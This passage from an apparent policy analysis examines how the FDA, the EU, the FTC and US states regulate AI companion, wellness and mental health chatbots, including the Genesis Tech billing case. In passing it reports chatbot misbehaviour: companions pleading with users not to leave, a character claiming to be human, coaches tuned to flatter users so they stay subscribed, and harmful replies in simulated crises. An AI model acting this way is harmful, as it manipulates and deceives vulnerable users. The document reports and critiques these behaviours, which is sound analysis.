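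In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. It suggests basing requirements on how much a product's output matters clinically and how independently the product acts, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. A chatbot that treated depression on its own would score high on both. The paper also proposes a "competency assessment" inspired by physician training. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. But FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and it concerns only products that are already devices. The agency lists separate guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction", with no publication date.

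### Should wellness chatbots count as devices?

Some critics think the FDA already has the power it needs. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile focus on ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer health questions using records that users upload. OpenAI says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Martin and Peile reply that the FDA can infer intended use from other evidence, including a product's design and what its maker knows about how customers use it. They argue that people will obviously ask ChatGPT Health about their symptoms, so a lack of guardrails against such questions is a design choice that reveals the product's real purpose.

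Martin and Peile make a good case that a disclaimer alone should not settle whether a product is a medical device. Saying that a company intends every use it fails to prevent is a bigger step, since that could make an ordinary health website a device. They distinguish ChatGPT Health from sites such as WebMD because it tailors its answers to a user's records. Their argument is therefore weaker for a Replika character, which doesn't present itself as an interpreter of medical records.

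Giving great weight to actual use could also discourage companies from studying it. OpenAI's published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning are valuable to researchers, but under this approach they might help prove that ChatGPT is a medical device.

Makers of wellness apps defend the current boundary. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the advisory committee that generative AI wellness products can remain low risk under current guidance and that people use them because they cannot get other help. When a committee member asked how his company separates wellness from medical use, he cited repeated notices that its app, Ash, cannot diagnose and that users should combine it with professional care. Hull's company benefits from this position, and the notices do little for users who ignore them.

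Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the same meeting that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed such warnings. She called the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed, because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area of products that companies market for one purpose and people use for another. Surveys support her point, since many people say they use generative AI as a substitute therapist.

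Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient urged the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. That would cover many products that now fall outside device regulation, but the agency would need either a new law or evidence that the makers intend their products to treat illness. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen warned that companies might use FDA approval to shield themselves when people harmed by a product seek redress.

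### The European test

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the maker's intended purpose, which regulators then assess. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Reaching the last mile?* with a wooden stick, which is a food accessory when sold for ice lollies and a medical device when sold for examining throats. They studied how design choices affect the legal status of a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke at home. Two design researchers assessed each option, and four legal scholars reviewed the results until everyone agreed.

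The study distinguishes four roles a chatbot can play. The invented sample replies below show how these roles might apply to a self-help app.

| Role | Sample reply | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, which displays stored information | "Your appointment is on Tuesday." | Not a device |
| Educator, which explains general health information | "Panic attacks can cause a racing heart." | Usually not a device |
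| Coach, which encourages healthy behaviour | "A short walk may help you unwind." | Not a device if the advice stays general |
| Clinical expert, which applies medical knowledge to the user's case | "Your symptoms suggest panic disorder." | Device, generally class IIa or higher |

A chatbot's regulatory status depends more on what it does than on its branding. A chatbot called an "AI doctor" may be only an educational tool if it gives general information, and a warm personality makes no difference unless it signals medical authority. An occasional odd reply does not change the chatbot's status, but repeated replies that conflict with its stated purpose may lead regulators to reassess it. This rule is more practical for language models than a ban on any reference to a disease. Marsfeldt and colleagues also conclude that encouraging users to see a clinician does not by itself give a chatbot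 a medical purpose.

Whether a product counts as a medical device can depend on its audience, even when the advice is the same. A suggestion to take a daily walk is wellness advice for the general public, but may be therapy when a company offers it to stroke survivors to help them recover movement. Personalisation also matters. A tip of the day that every user sees is unlikely to make a chatbot a device, but advice based on a user's known illness probably does. A companion app that remembers a user's panic disorder and sends her reminders about managing it could therefore come closer to being a device, even if its advertising stays the same.

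Once software counts as a medical device, its class depends on how much harm a mistake could cause. Makers can certify class I products themselves. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. That class requires clinical evidence and review by an outside body, and it also makes the product high-risk under the EU AI Act. Software is class IIb if a mistake could cause serious deterioration, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A chatbot that treated severe depression on its own might well belong in class III, because a bad answer could contribute to a suicide.

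The stroke study is only a guide to how regulators might treat a mental health product, and it cautions that interpretations vary. Its researchers knew of no purely generative chatbot certified under the regulation. The medical chatbot Prof. Valmed was certified as a class IIb device, but it retrieves its answers from a controlled database, so reviewers can trace them to approved documents. A companion that generates its own replies about someone's divorce has no comparable set of approved answers to check.

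## What the Federal Trade Commission can do and has done

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The ban applies whether an app offers treatment, companionship or horoscopes, so the FTC can act against coaching and companion apps that the FDA does not regulate as medical devices. The FTC has pursued app companies over their billing and use of data more readily than over the guidance they give.

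### The legal tests

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It judges the overall impression, so a true sentence in small print does not make up for a false headline. If an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

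A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement.

A seller must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. For claims about health benefits, the FTC generally expects randomised controlled trials in people, according to its 2022 guidance. Advertising a benefit without such evidence is itself deceptive, because buyers assume the seller has evidence.

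The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) covers online subscriptions and other offers that treat a customer's silence as consent to further charges, such as free trials that turn into paid plans. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

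The choice of law also affects how much a company can lose, and a hidden renewal charge is a much greater financial risk for an app company than bad advice. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had long used to win refunds in court allows only orders to stop the conduct. To get refunds for an ordinary section 5 violation, the agency must now usually win an administrative case and then show in court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A ROSCA violation counts as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency can seek refunds immediately, along with civil penalties. *FTC Halts Eight-App Subscription Network*, a note by the law firm Revera, puts those penalties at up to $53,088 per violation. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case about how it signed people up for Prime and how they had to cancel.

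### An app "proven to reduce anxiety"

Suppose a company advertises a coaching app as "proven to reduce anxiety". The FTC presumes that health claims are material, and a reasonable buyer would take "proven" to mean that researchers had tested the app and found that it worked. If no such study exists, the advertisement is deceptive even if the app does reduce anxiety.

A suitable study would be a randomised trial that tested this app on people like those the advertisement addresses, used a recognised measure of anxiety and found a difference large enough to matter. Little of the published evidence on wellness chatbots would qualify. The company could not rely on Therabot's result, because it comes from a different product. Flourish's trial might justify saying that the app helped students feel calmer, but not that it reduces anxiety.

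The FTC regularly brings cases of this kind. In July 2026 it finalised a settlement with a company that had advertised a supplement as clinically proven to make children grow taller, according to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (July 29, 2026)*. The FTC had alleged that the claim had no scientific evidence behind it, and the defendants agreed to a $4 million judgment. The agency has applied the same principle to AI, acting against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing showed 53% accuracy on general text, and DoNotPay, which promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human one. A company that offers a "free personal AI therapist" also invites comparison with a human professional.

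Changing the slogan to "feel less anxious" would help the company more with the FDA than with the FTC, because the FTC would still require a reasonable basis for a promise about how users will feel. Vague praise such as "your kindest listener" avoids trouble with both agencies, so a cautious company has good reason to prefer it.

### A companion that pleads with the user to stay

A companion that begs a user not to leave is a harder case. Suppose she types goodbye and the character replies that it will be lonely without her. The FTC could argue that the reply is deceptive because it implies that the software has feelings she would hurt by leaving. The company would answer that it tells every user the character is AI. If the company markets the app to lonely people, the FTC could ask what a reasonable lonely person would believe. The FTC would also have to show that the plea was likely to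 change what the user did, which would be easier if the character pleaded while she was cancelling a paid plan.

An unfairness claim requires a substantial injury but does not depend on what the user believes. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people in the conversation for less than two minutes on average. A small harm to a great many people can count as substantial, but under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The agency would want evidence of lost money or lasting dependence, and no study has yet linked farewell messages to either.

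The company would also argue that users can avoid the harm by closing the app. The FTC's best reply is that the plea is designed to make closing the app harder. On the last part of the test, the company would struggle to name a benefit unless the user had asked for a possessive character in a role-play.

ROSCA is relevant if the chatbot's plea to stay is part of the cancellation process. If a subscriber can cancel only by telling the character, and the character argues with her, the company has probably not provided the simple way to stop charges that the law requires. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over what a chatbot says when a user says goodbye.

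### Genesis Tech's billing path

The FTC's most relevant recent case is about subscriptions. On June 2, 2026, it sued 15 companies and eight people connected with Genesis Tech, a Kyiv-based group whose products include self-help courses and psychic readings. Genesis Tech was founded in 2008 and was one of the few Ukrainian technology firms to be valued at more than $1 billion, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US trade regulator accuses billion dollar Ukrainian IT giant of fraud*. The company did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

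The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that companies in Cyprus marketed the products while counterparts in Delaware, each headed by a US resident, gave them access to American payment systems. According to the complaint, five product lines used the same method, turning a cheap "personalised" offer into a costly subscription that was hard to cancel.

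Wisey sold productivity courses to people who thought they might have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its advertisements used lines such as "How rare is your ADHD type?" and led to a one-minute quiz. The FTC alleges that Wisey told everyone who took the quiz that they struggled with ADHD to some extent, whatever they answered. It told even people who reported no symptoms that they had "low-level" ADHD and below-average life satisfaction. Wisey then asked for their email address and told them that a personal four-week plan was ready.

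The next page showed a ten-minute countdown. Anyone who hesitated could spin a wheel for a discount, which always landed on the largest prize, 67% off, and reset the clock. Prices appeared as less than a dollar a day, with a one-month plan already selected. The renewal terms were below the flashing "GET MY PLAN" button, in the smallest text on the page, grey on grey. The first month cost $19.99 and each later month $59.99. The payment form that followed did not mention renewal.

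After customers paid, Wisey offered them e-books for "$9.99 only!", but this purchase also renewed, at $45 a month. A customer who accepted both offers and overlooked the small print would expect to pay $29.98 in total but would have paid $554.93 by the sixth monthly charge.

The product was a library of several dozen videos and articles. None was personalised and none mentioned ADHD, according to the FTC. A button marked "Unlock Training" charged a further fee without asking for consent. Wisey told customers in its policy that they could cancel in their account settings, but the settings had no such option. Customer support often ignored emails or asked people to justify leaving, and some customers were still charged after support confirmed their cancellation.

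Nebula, which sold horoscopes and chats with psychics, used a softer approach. Its advertisements promised a "$1 horoscope" or a free birth chart. The quiz asked, for example, whether the user had "intuitively powerful women" in her family, and sometimes asked for a photograph of her palm. Nebula then told her that the reading cost the company $13.67 but invited her to choose a price she found comfortable.

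If a Nebula customer chose $5, the next page offered a "Personalized reading" for that price, and the payment form stated that she would be charged "only $5". According to the small print, paying also enrolled her in a subscription that cost $45 every 30 days after a one-week trial. Nebula sometimes charged the trial fee and the first subscription payment together. The FTC alleges that customers often got generic astrology and prompts to buy credits for psychic chats, and that many could not find a working way to cancel.

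The complaint gives US revenue through PayPal for each product line.

| Product line | Period | US revenue through PayPal |
|---|---|---|
| Nebula (horoscopes and psychic chats) | January 2023 to June 2025 | $37.4 million |
| MadMuscles, Harna and Unimeal (fitness and diet) | January 2023 to June 2025 | $32.7 million |
| Wisey (ADHD and productivity courses) | January 2023 to August 2025 | $15.4 million |
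| Lumi (fashion advice) | December 2023 to June 2025 | $14.1 million |
| PDF Guru and PDF Master (document editing) | March 2023 to August 2025 | $6.5 million |

These add up to about $106 million, more than a third of it from Nebula. Worldwide, the five lines earned nearly $250 million between early 2023 and mid-2025. Almost $700 million passed through the wider group's linked PayPal accounts in the year to September 2025, including money the companies later refunded.

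### The court orders and the current status

The FTC sued on June 2. Two days later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued an *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order as Modified with Asset Freeze* (2026), which halted the alleged practices and froze the defendants' assets before they could respond. The FTC announced the case on June 17, which some news reports gave as the filing date.

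The five Delaware companies and the five US residents at first opposed an injunction, then agreed to a *Stipulated Preliminary Injunction*, which the court entered on June 30. The ten Cyprus companies, the two founders and the companies' Cypriot director did not appear. On July 2 the court issued a *Preliminary Injunction as to Non-Stipulating Defendants* (2026) against them. It found that the FTC was likely to win on all five counts, kept the asset freeze and ordered them to disclose their terms clearly, get consent before charging and let people cancel easily.

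This finding is preliminary, and the 13 defendants it covers had offered no defence. The FTC lists the case as pending, and there seems to have been no final judgment or refund to customers so far. Pressure has also come from Meta. After the lawsuit, it restricted the advertising accounts of Codefinity, another business in the Genesis group, which then laid off about 35 people, according to Економічна правда's *Одна з компаній екосистеми Genesis скоротила понад половину працівників*.

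The July injunction contains a definition that could matter to other app companies. It requires disclosures in an app to be "unavoidable". When a company aims its selling at a particular group, for example children or people who are dying, reasonable members of that group must also be able to understand the disclosures. By the same reasoning, grey text on a grey background would be especially hard to defend in an offer aimed at people who have trouble paying attention.

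### Why the quality of the guidance is not at issue

The FTC describes Wisey as a program that "purports to diagnose and treat ADHD symptoms", and the quiz, as the FTC describes it, would diagnose a healthy person with a disorder. Yet none of the five counts concerns that diagnosis. One alleges deceptive failure to disclose the terms, one unfair charges without authorisation, and three breaches of ROSCA. The FTC also says in the complaint that the products were not personalised and did not perform as advertised, but no count depends on this. The FTC does not challenge Nebula's readings either.

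If Wisey had shown the $59.99 price in large type and provided a working cancel button, the FTC would have lost most of its case, even if the quiz still gave everyone an ADHD result. The agency may have chosen its counts for practical reasons. Screenshots can prove that a price was hidden, whereas a dispute over ADHD would need medical experts, and ROSCA lets the FTC seek refunds directly. For Nebula, challenging the readings themselves might also raise the question of religious belief that limited what the jury could consider in *Ballard*.

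The case is still useful against AI apps, although the FTC's account of Wisey and Nebula does not mention AI. The law firm Davis+Gilbert points out in *FTC Continues Crackdown on Subscription Businesses* (2026) that the FTC judged the whole path from advertisement to cancellation, including the quizzes. The FTC argues that such tasks make people reluctant to waste the effort they have put in. A companion app that lets a user spend half an hour designing a character before showing a price has a similar effect. Davis+Gilbert also warns that phrases such as "total due today" can mislead even when literally true.

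### The information orders and the Replika complaint

The FTC has also begun to examine chatbots themselves. In September 2025 it sent information orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand written answers from companies without first accusing them of breaking the law.

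The orders focused on chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, what they tell users and parents, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The answers could fill some of the largest gaps in the research on attachment, since only the companies know whether they tested how a more affectionate character affects retention.

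The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from these orders, which is not unusual. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The newer orders went to large companies and Character.AI's developer, but not to any maker of a coaching, mood or religious app. Luka, the maker of Replika, did not receive one either, although advocacy groups had complained to the FTC about the company eight months earlier.

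In that complaint, filed in January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project accused Luka of overstating the evidence that Replika helps people and of designing it to make users emotionally dependent. The first accusation fits the deception test well, because the FTC could compare each advertisement with the research behind it. The second would need an unfairness case, and injury would be as difficult to prove as it is for the farewell messages.

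The FTC does not seem to have taken any public action against Luka in response. Outsiders can't tell whether the agency rejected the complaint, because it has no duty to answer complaints and normally keeps its investigations confidential. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* lists the FTC among several bodies that held hearings, sent letters or opened investigations into chatbot safety in 2025. Only a public case would show whether the agency considers emotional dependence an injury.

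### What happens to confided data

The FTC has a stronger record on private information. Its best-known mental health case concerned BetterHelp, an online service that connects people with human therapists. BetterHelp asked people signing up about matters such as depression and medication, and promised to keep what they disclosed private. In 2023 the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had nevertheless given email addresses, internet addresses and some questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising. For example, the company had allegedly used a list of past customers to have Facebook find similar people.

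BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC's order banned it from sharing health data for advertising. The agency accused BetterHelp of deception, and also of unfairness for disclosing health information without people's express consent. A company that offers an AI coach without promising privacy could therefore still break the law by sharing what users tell it about their moods.

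This reasoning could also apply to changes in a company's terms. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning of unfairly applying a new privacy policy to information it had collected under an older, stricter one. Most of the companion apps that Rauh and colleagues audited reserve the right to change their terms immediately and without notice. A company that used such a clause to sell old conversations would be taking a serious legal risk.

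The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it does not cover most wellness apps. The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, in force since 2009, partly fills this gap by covering companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. These are electronic records that can draw health information from more than one source and that exist mainly for the user. After a breach, the company must notify the people affected and the FTC, and sometimes the media.

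A mood app that combines a user's diary with sleep data from her watch probably keeps such a record. A companion app that stores only what she types may not, even if she has told it more about her health than the watch could record. Under the rule, a company's own disclosure of data can be a breach. In its first case under the rule, in 2023, the FTC accused the prescription discount company GoodRx of failing to report that it had disclosed health data to advertisers.

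In September 2026, the FTC appears to have withdrawn its September 2021 policy statement, which had announced that it would apply its 2009 breach notification rule to health apps and connected devices. Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule* refers to a "rule" in its headline, but its summary describes the withdrawal of a "policy" on these products. Withdrawing the statement does not repeal the rule, which the FTC amended in 2024 to cover health apps explicitly, including those for mental health, and to count unauthorised disclosure as a breach. To undo those amendments, the agency would normally have to propose a change and take public comments.

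Makers of mood apps should therefore assume the duty to report breaches still applies. The withdrawal may mean the current commissioners are less interested in enforcing that duty, but they can still use section 5 against a company that misuses data its users have confided.

### One company at a time

The FTC's law on apps comes mostly from individual cases, most of which end in settlements. A settlement binds only the company that signs it. Other companies can read it as a warning, but no court has tested the FTC's legal theory, and a small developer may never hear of the settlement. Nebula had been on sale for more than five years by the time of the Genesis complaint.

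The FTC has difficulty making general rules. In 2024 it adopted "click-to-cancel" amendments that would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck them down in July 2025 on procedural grounds, and the agency reopened the subject in early 2026. Until it finishes, it has to rely on ROSCA's vaguer requirement that companies provide a "simple" way to cancel, as it did against Genesis Tech.

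The FTC Act also mostly exempts genuine non-profit organisations. The agency can pursue a company that sells video calls with an AI Jesus, but probably not a charitable ministry that offers a similar character for free.

### The dispute over steering AI answers

In a policy statement proposed on July 1, 2026, the FTC warned that companies may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC argues that users expect the most accurate answer because companies market AI as helpful, so steering a model towards another goal without telling users misleads them. Companies could avoid liability by clearly disclosing the other goal.

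Keith Fentonmiller argues in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026) that the proposal is an overreach. He compares it to the agency's 1978 attempt to restrict television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers. He objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that deciding how a model should answer is editing, which the First Amendment protects. He cites Supreme Court decisions that protect video games and the way social media platforms select content. Neither decision concerned a language model, so the comparison with those cases is plausible but unsettled.

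Fentonmiller's example of a religious app is Truthly, a chatbot openly promoted as Catholic and as telling users the truth. He fears that the FTC could find those two messages contradictory and treat the disclosure of its Catholic outlook as ineffective. Few people seem likely to download a Catholic chatbot and feel misled by Catholic answers. The deeper problem is that the agency would need a standard of accuracy, which *Ballard* would make very hard to set for religious answers. Techdirt notes that in 2004 the FTC's chairman similarly refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news itself.

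The proposed statement probably poses little threat to crisis protocols. A company that tells users it will show a helpline number when they mention suicide has disclosed what it is doing, and few people would consider the number a distortion of the truth. A company that dislikes a state's safety law could still cite the statement as a reason to do the minimum. But the statement would not have the force of law even in final form, so it could not cancel a state's requirements by itself.

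The FTC aimed the proposal at state laws, but its argument could apply at least as well to a sycophantic AI life coach. If users expect accurate answers, a company that knowingly trains its chatbot to agree with them because agreement keeps them subscribed is steering the model towards a goal it has not disclosed.

### Who controls the commission

By law the FTC can have five members, no more than three from one party, and Congress allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed the Democratic commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025. In the resulting case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled that the president may remove commissioners, as the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (July 29, 2026)* notes. Only two commissioners voted on the Genesis complaint, and both supported it.

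The ruling gives the president more influence over which cases the agency brings, but it does not change the tests for deception or unfairness. The agency has pursued fraudulent billing under both parties. A change of president is more likely to affect newer ideas, such as treating emotional dependence as an injury, because no settled case supports them and they depend on commissioners willing to try them. FTC orders against individual companies typically last 20 years, but a new majority can withdraw a policy statement with a single vote.

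## State laws on companion and therapy chatbots in the United States

State legislatures have written general rules of the kind the FTC finds difficult to make. Companion chatbot laws set requirements for chatbots that sustain human-like relationships with users. A separate group of laws covers chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states that had companion chatbot laws by September 1, 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. No other state seems to have passed such a law since, but California and New York have each enacted a second, stricter one, bringing the total to at least 14 laws.

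Tobey and colleagues also count at least eight laws that cover only mental health chatbots, in Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. That number appears unchanged. Only Rhode Island is on both lists, so 19 states have at least one law of either kind. More may follow, since legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

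### What the companion chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" (Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*). The definition also includes sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Most states use similar wording, but five, including Colorado and Connecticut, cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". Every state except Hawaii exempts business tools and some narrow uses, such as a limited feature in a video game.

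| Law | Chatbots covered | Crisis protocol | Rules for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | Those that can meet social needs | Published protocol, with yearly reports from July 2027 | Reminders every three hours, limits on sexual content |
| Oregon | Those that sustain a relationship | Further help, based on clinical practice, if the danger continues | Reasonable measures against listed harms |
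| Colorado | Any that simulate human conversation | Escalation for repeated or severe signs of danger | Company must estimate users' ages |
| Connecticut | Any that simulate human conversation | Referral to crisis services | No chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms |

All twelve laws require companies to tell users they are talking to AI. New York's 2025 law requires reminders at least every three hours of continuous use for everyone, whereas California's SB 243 requires them only for users the company knows are minors, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. For adults, California requires a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human.

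A chatbot character may contradict the notice on the screen. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, quotes a Character.AI character that answered "Yes, I am" when asked in November 2026 whether it was human. Character.AI displays disclaimers, so in California it could argue that no reasonable person would be misled. Washington's law will require companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human, so the answer itself could violate that law.

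Every law also requires a crisis protocol, usually as a condition of offering the chatbot. Oregon's requirement is the most demanding. Companies there must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how the chatbot responds when a user keeps talking about suicide after being given a helpline number. This is sensible because people at higher risk seem to be less interested in referrals. California relies more on reporting. From July 2027, companies must send yearly figures to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The figures will show how often chatbots refer users to a crisis line, but not whether those users called it.

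All of the twelve laws except New York's 2025 law and Rhode Island's give minors extra protection. Most require "reasonable measures" against harms such as sexual content, rewards for staying in the app and emotional manipulation, so a company that took sensible precautions can defend itself if its chatbot gives a harmful reply. Connecticut instead forbids companies from offering minors a chatbot that they could reasonably foresee "is capable of" the listed harms. In the simulated crises described earlier, even the best product gave at least one harmful reply in nearly half of its conversations. A company would therefore struggle to call such replies unforeseeable, and the safest way to comply may be to exclude minors.

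Most of these laws protect a minor only if the company knows, or has reason to know, the user's age. Colorado requires companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate it. The attorney general's draft rules, published on August 11, 2026, may matter as much as the statute for questions such as whether a small developer can simply ask for a date of birth. Tobey and colleagues expect the rules to shape enforcement. Colorado's law also restricts chatbots from posing as licensed professionals outside mental health, including dietitians and lawyers.

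SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. The minimum matters because emotional harm is hard to value, and few lawyers would take a case worth $50. Under New York's 2025 law, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day.

### California's audits

On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The bill passed the state Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*).

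The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to assess and reduce risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, starting on July 1, 2027. Companies that admit children must turn off notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default, with some leeway on memory for users aged 16 and 17. They must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming emotions, expressing romantic interest, flattering excessively or asking the child to buy things to keep the relationship going. Several of these are standard features of the companion apps that Rauh and colleagues audited.

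The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is an FDA-regulated medical device. The FDA has authorised no generative AI product for a mental health condition, so California has come close to ruling out AI therapy for children, at least from products that count as companion chatbots.

Under the measure's text, when a child is in credible and imminent danger of self-harm, a company can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It has to try to tell a parent if it knows that conversations with the chatbot led the child to serious self-harm. These rules are less strict than Lecher reports, which is that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

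Independent auditors must check compliance by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's first release if that is later, and then every two years. The public will see only a high-level summary. The attorney general will receive a longer one and can demand the full report for cause. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032, which probably exempts nearly every specialised companion, wellness and religious app until then. Bible Chat, for example, was earning an estimated $750,000 a month in early 2025. The early audits will therefore apply mainly to the large companies behind general-purpose assistants, although the companion app Replika performed far worse than most of those assistants in the simulated crises.

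SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and because the deletion has no start date of its own, it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most new California laws. The replacement duties begin six months later. In between, children in California would have only the general disclosure and crisis rules that also cover adults.

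### New York's list of unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. The list includes dangerous behavior, such as promoting suicide or telling a child to keep secrets, but also ordinary parts of a companion or coach, including flattery, personal opinions, unprompted questions about feelings and any suggestion of a personal or professional relationship. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of any algorithm trained on it.

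Companies cannot offer these features to anyone in New York until they have checked that the user is an adult. They can accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. An adult who declines the check therefore gets the children's version.

Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called New York's law the country's strongest on children's AI safety (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the law's categories are broadly worded or undefined. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the Forum's example of a chatbot that says it is proud of a child for confiding in it. A court could see that reply as harmless encouragement or as illegal flattery.

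The rule on memory may do some harm. A chatbot cannot use personal or health information that a minor gave it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. If a child mentions a peanut allergy on Monday and asks on Tuesday about a chocolate bar with peanuts, the chatbot may not be allowed to use Monday's conversation to warn her. California lets parents turn memory back on, but New York has no such exception.

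### Three products under two definitions

SB 243's definition is narrower than the one in New York's 2026 law, which covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The likely results below are interpretations, because courts have not settled them yet.

| Product | SB 243 (narrow) | New York's 2026 law (broad) |
|---|---|---|
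| Goal-setting coach without a persona | Probably not covered | Covered unless it can discuss only its set task |
| AI Jesus that remembers the user | Probably covered | Covered |
| General-purpose assistant | Probably covered, but open to dispute | Covered |

A wellness coach is the most likely to fall outside California's SB 243, because it helps the user plan a week of exercise and does not act as a friend. In New York, its maker might rely on the exemption for tools that provide "efficiency improvements", but only if the chatbot cannot respond on other subjects. A coach built on an open-ended model would lose the exemption if it replied when a user mentioned her divorce. It might then be unable to recall the goals that teenage users set the previous day.

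A Jesus character that remembers earlier conversations meets most of California's definition because it has human traits and sustains a relationship. The character offers comfort and company, so its maker would seem to have a weak argument that it meets spiritual needs rather than social ones. It also closely matches New York's list of unsafe features because it presents itself as alive and takes the role of an authority figure. Text With Jesus is rated 4+, so Catloaf Software will probably have to check its New York users' ages or give them a much plainer chatbot.

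General-purpose assistants are the hardest to classify under SB 243. The law's definition is based on what a system is capable of, and people plainly use ChatGPT for company, though companies can say they designed their assistants for work and study. SB 1119 uses the same definition and is named after a ChatGPT user, so legislators evidently expected it to cover ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues consider the definition reasonably broad but want the law to include general-purpose assistants unambiguously, because these provide most of the emotional support people get from AI.

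These laws protect adults much less than they protect children. Once New York users have proved they are adults, the 2026 law no longer restricts how the chatbot can treat them. The state's 2025 law still applies, but only to systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It probably would not cover the goal-setting coach, and it might not cover an assistant. Adults in California get the AI notice, the crisis protocol and the right to sue under SB 243, but no limits on a chatbot's flattery, memory or pleas for them to stay.

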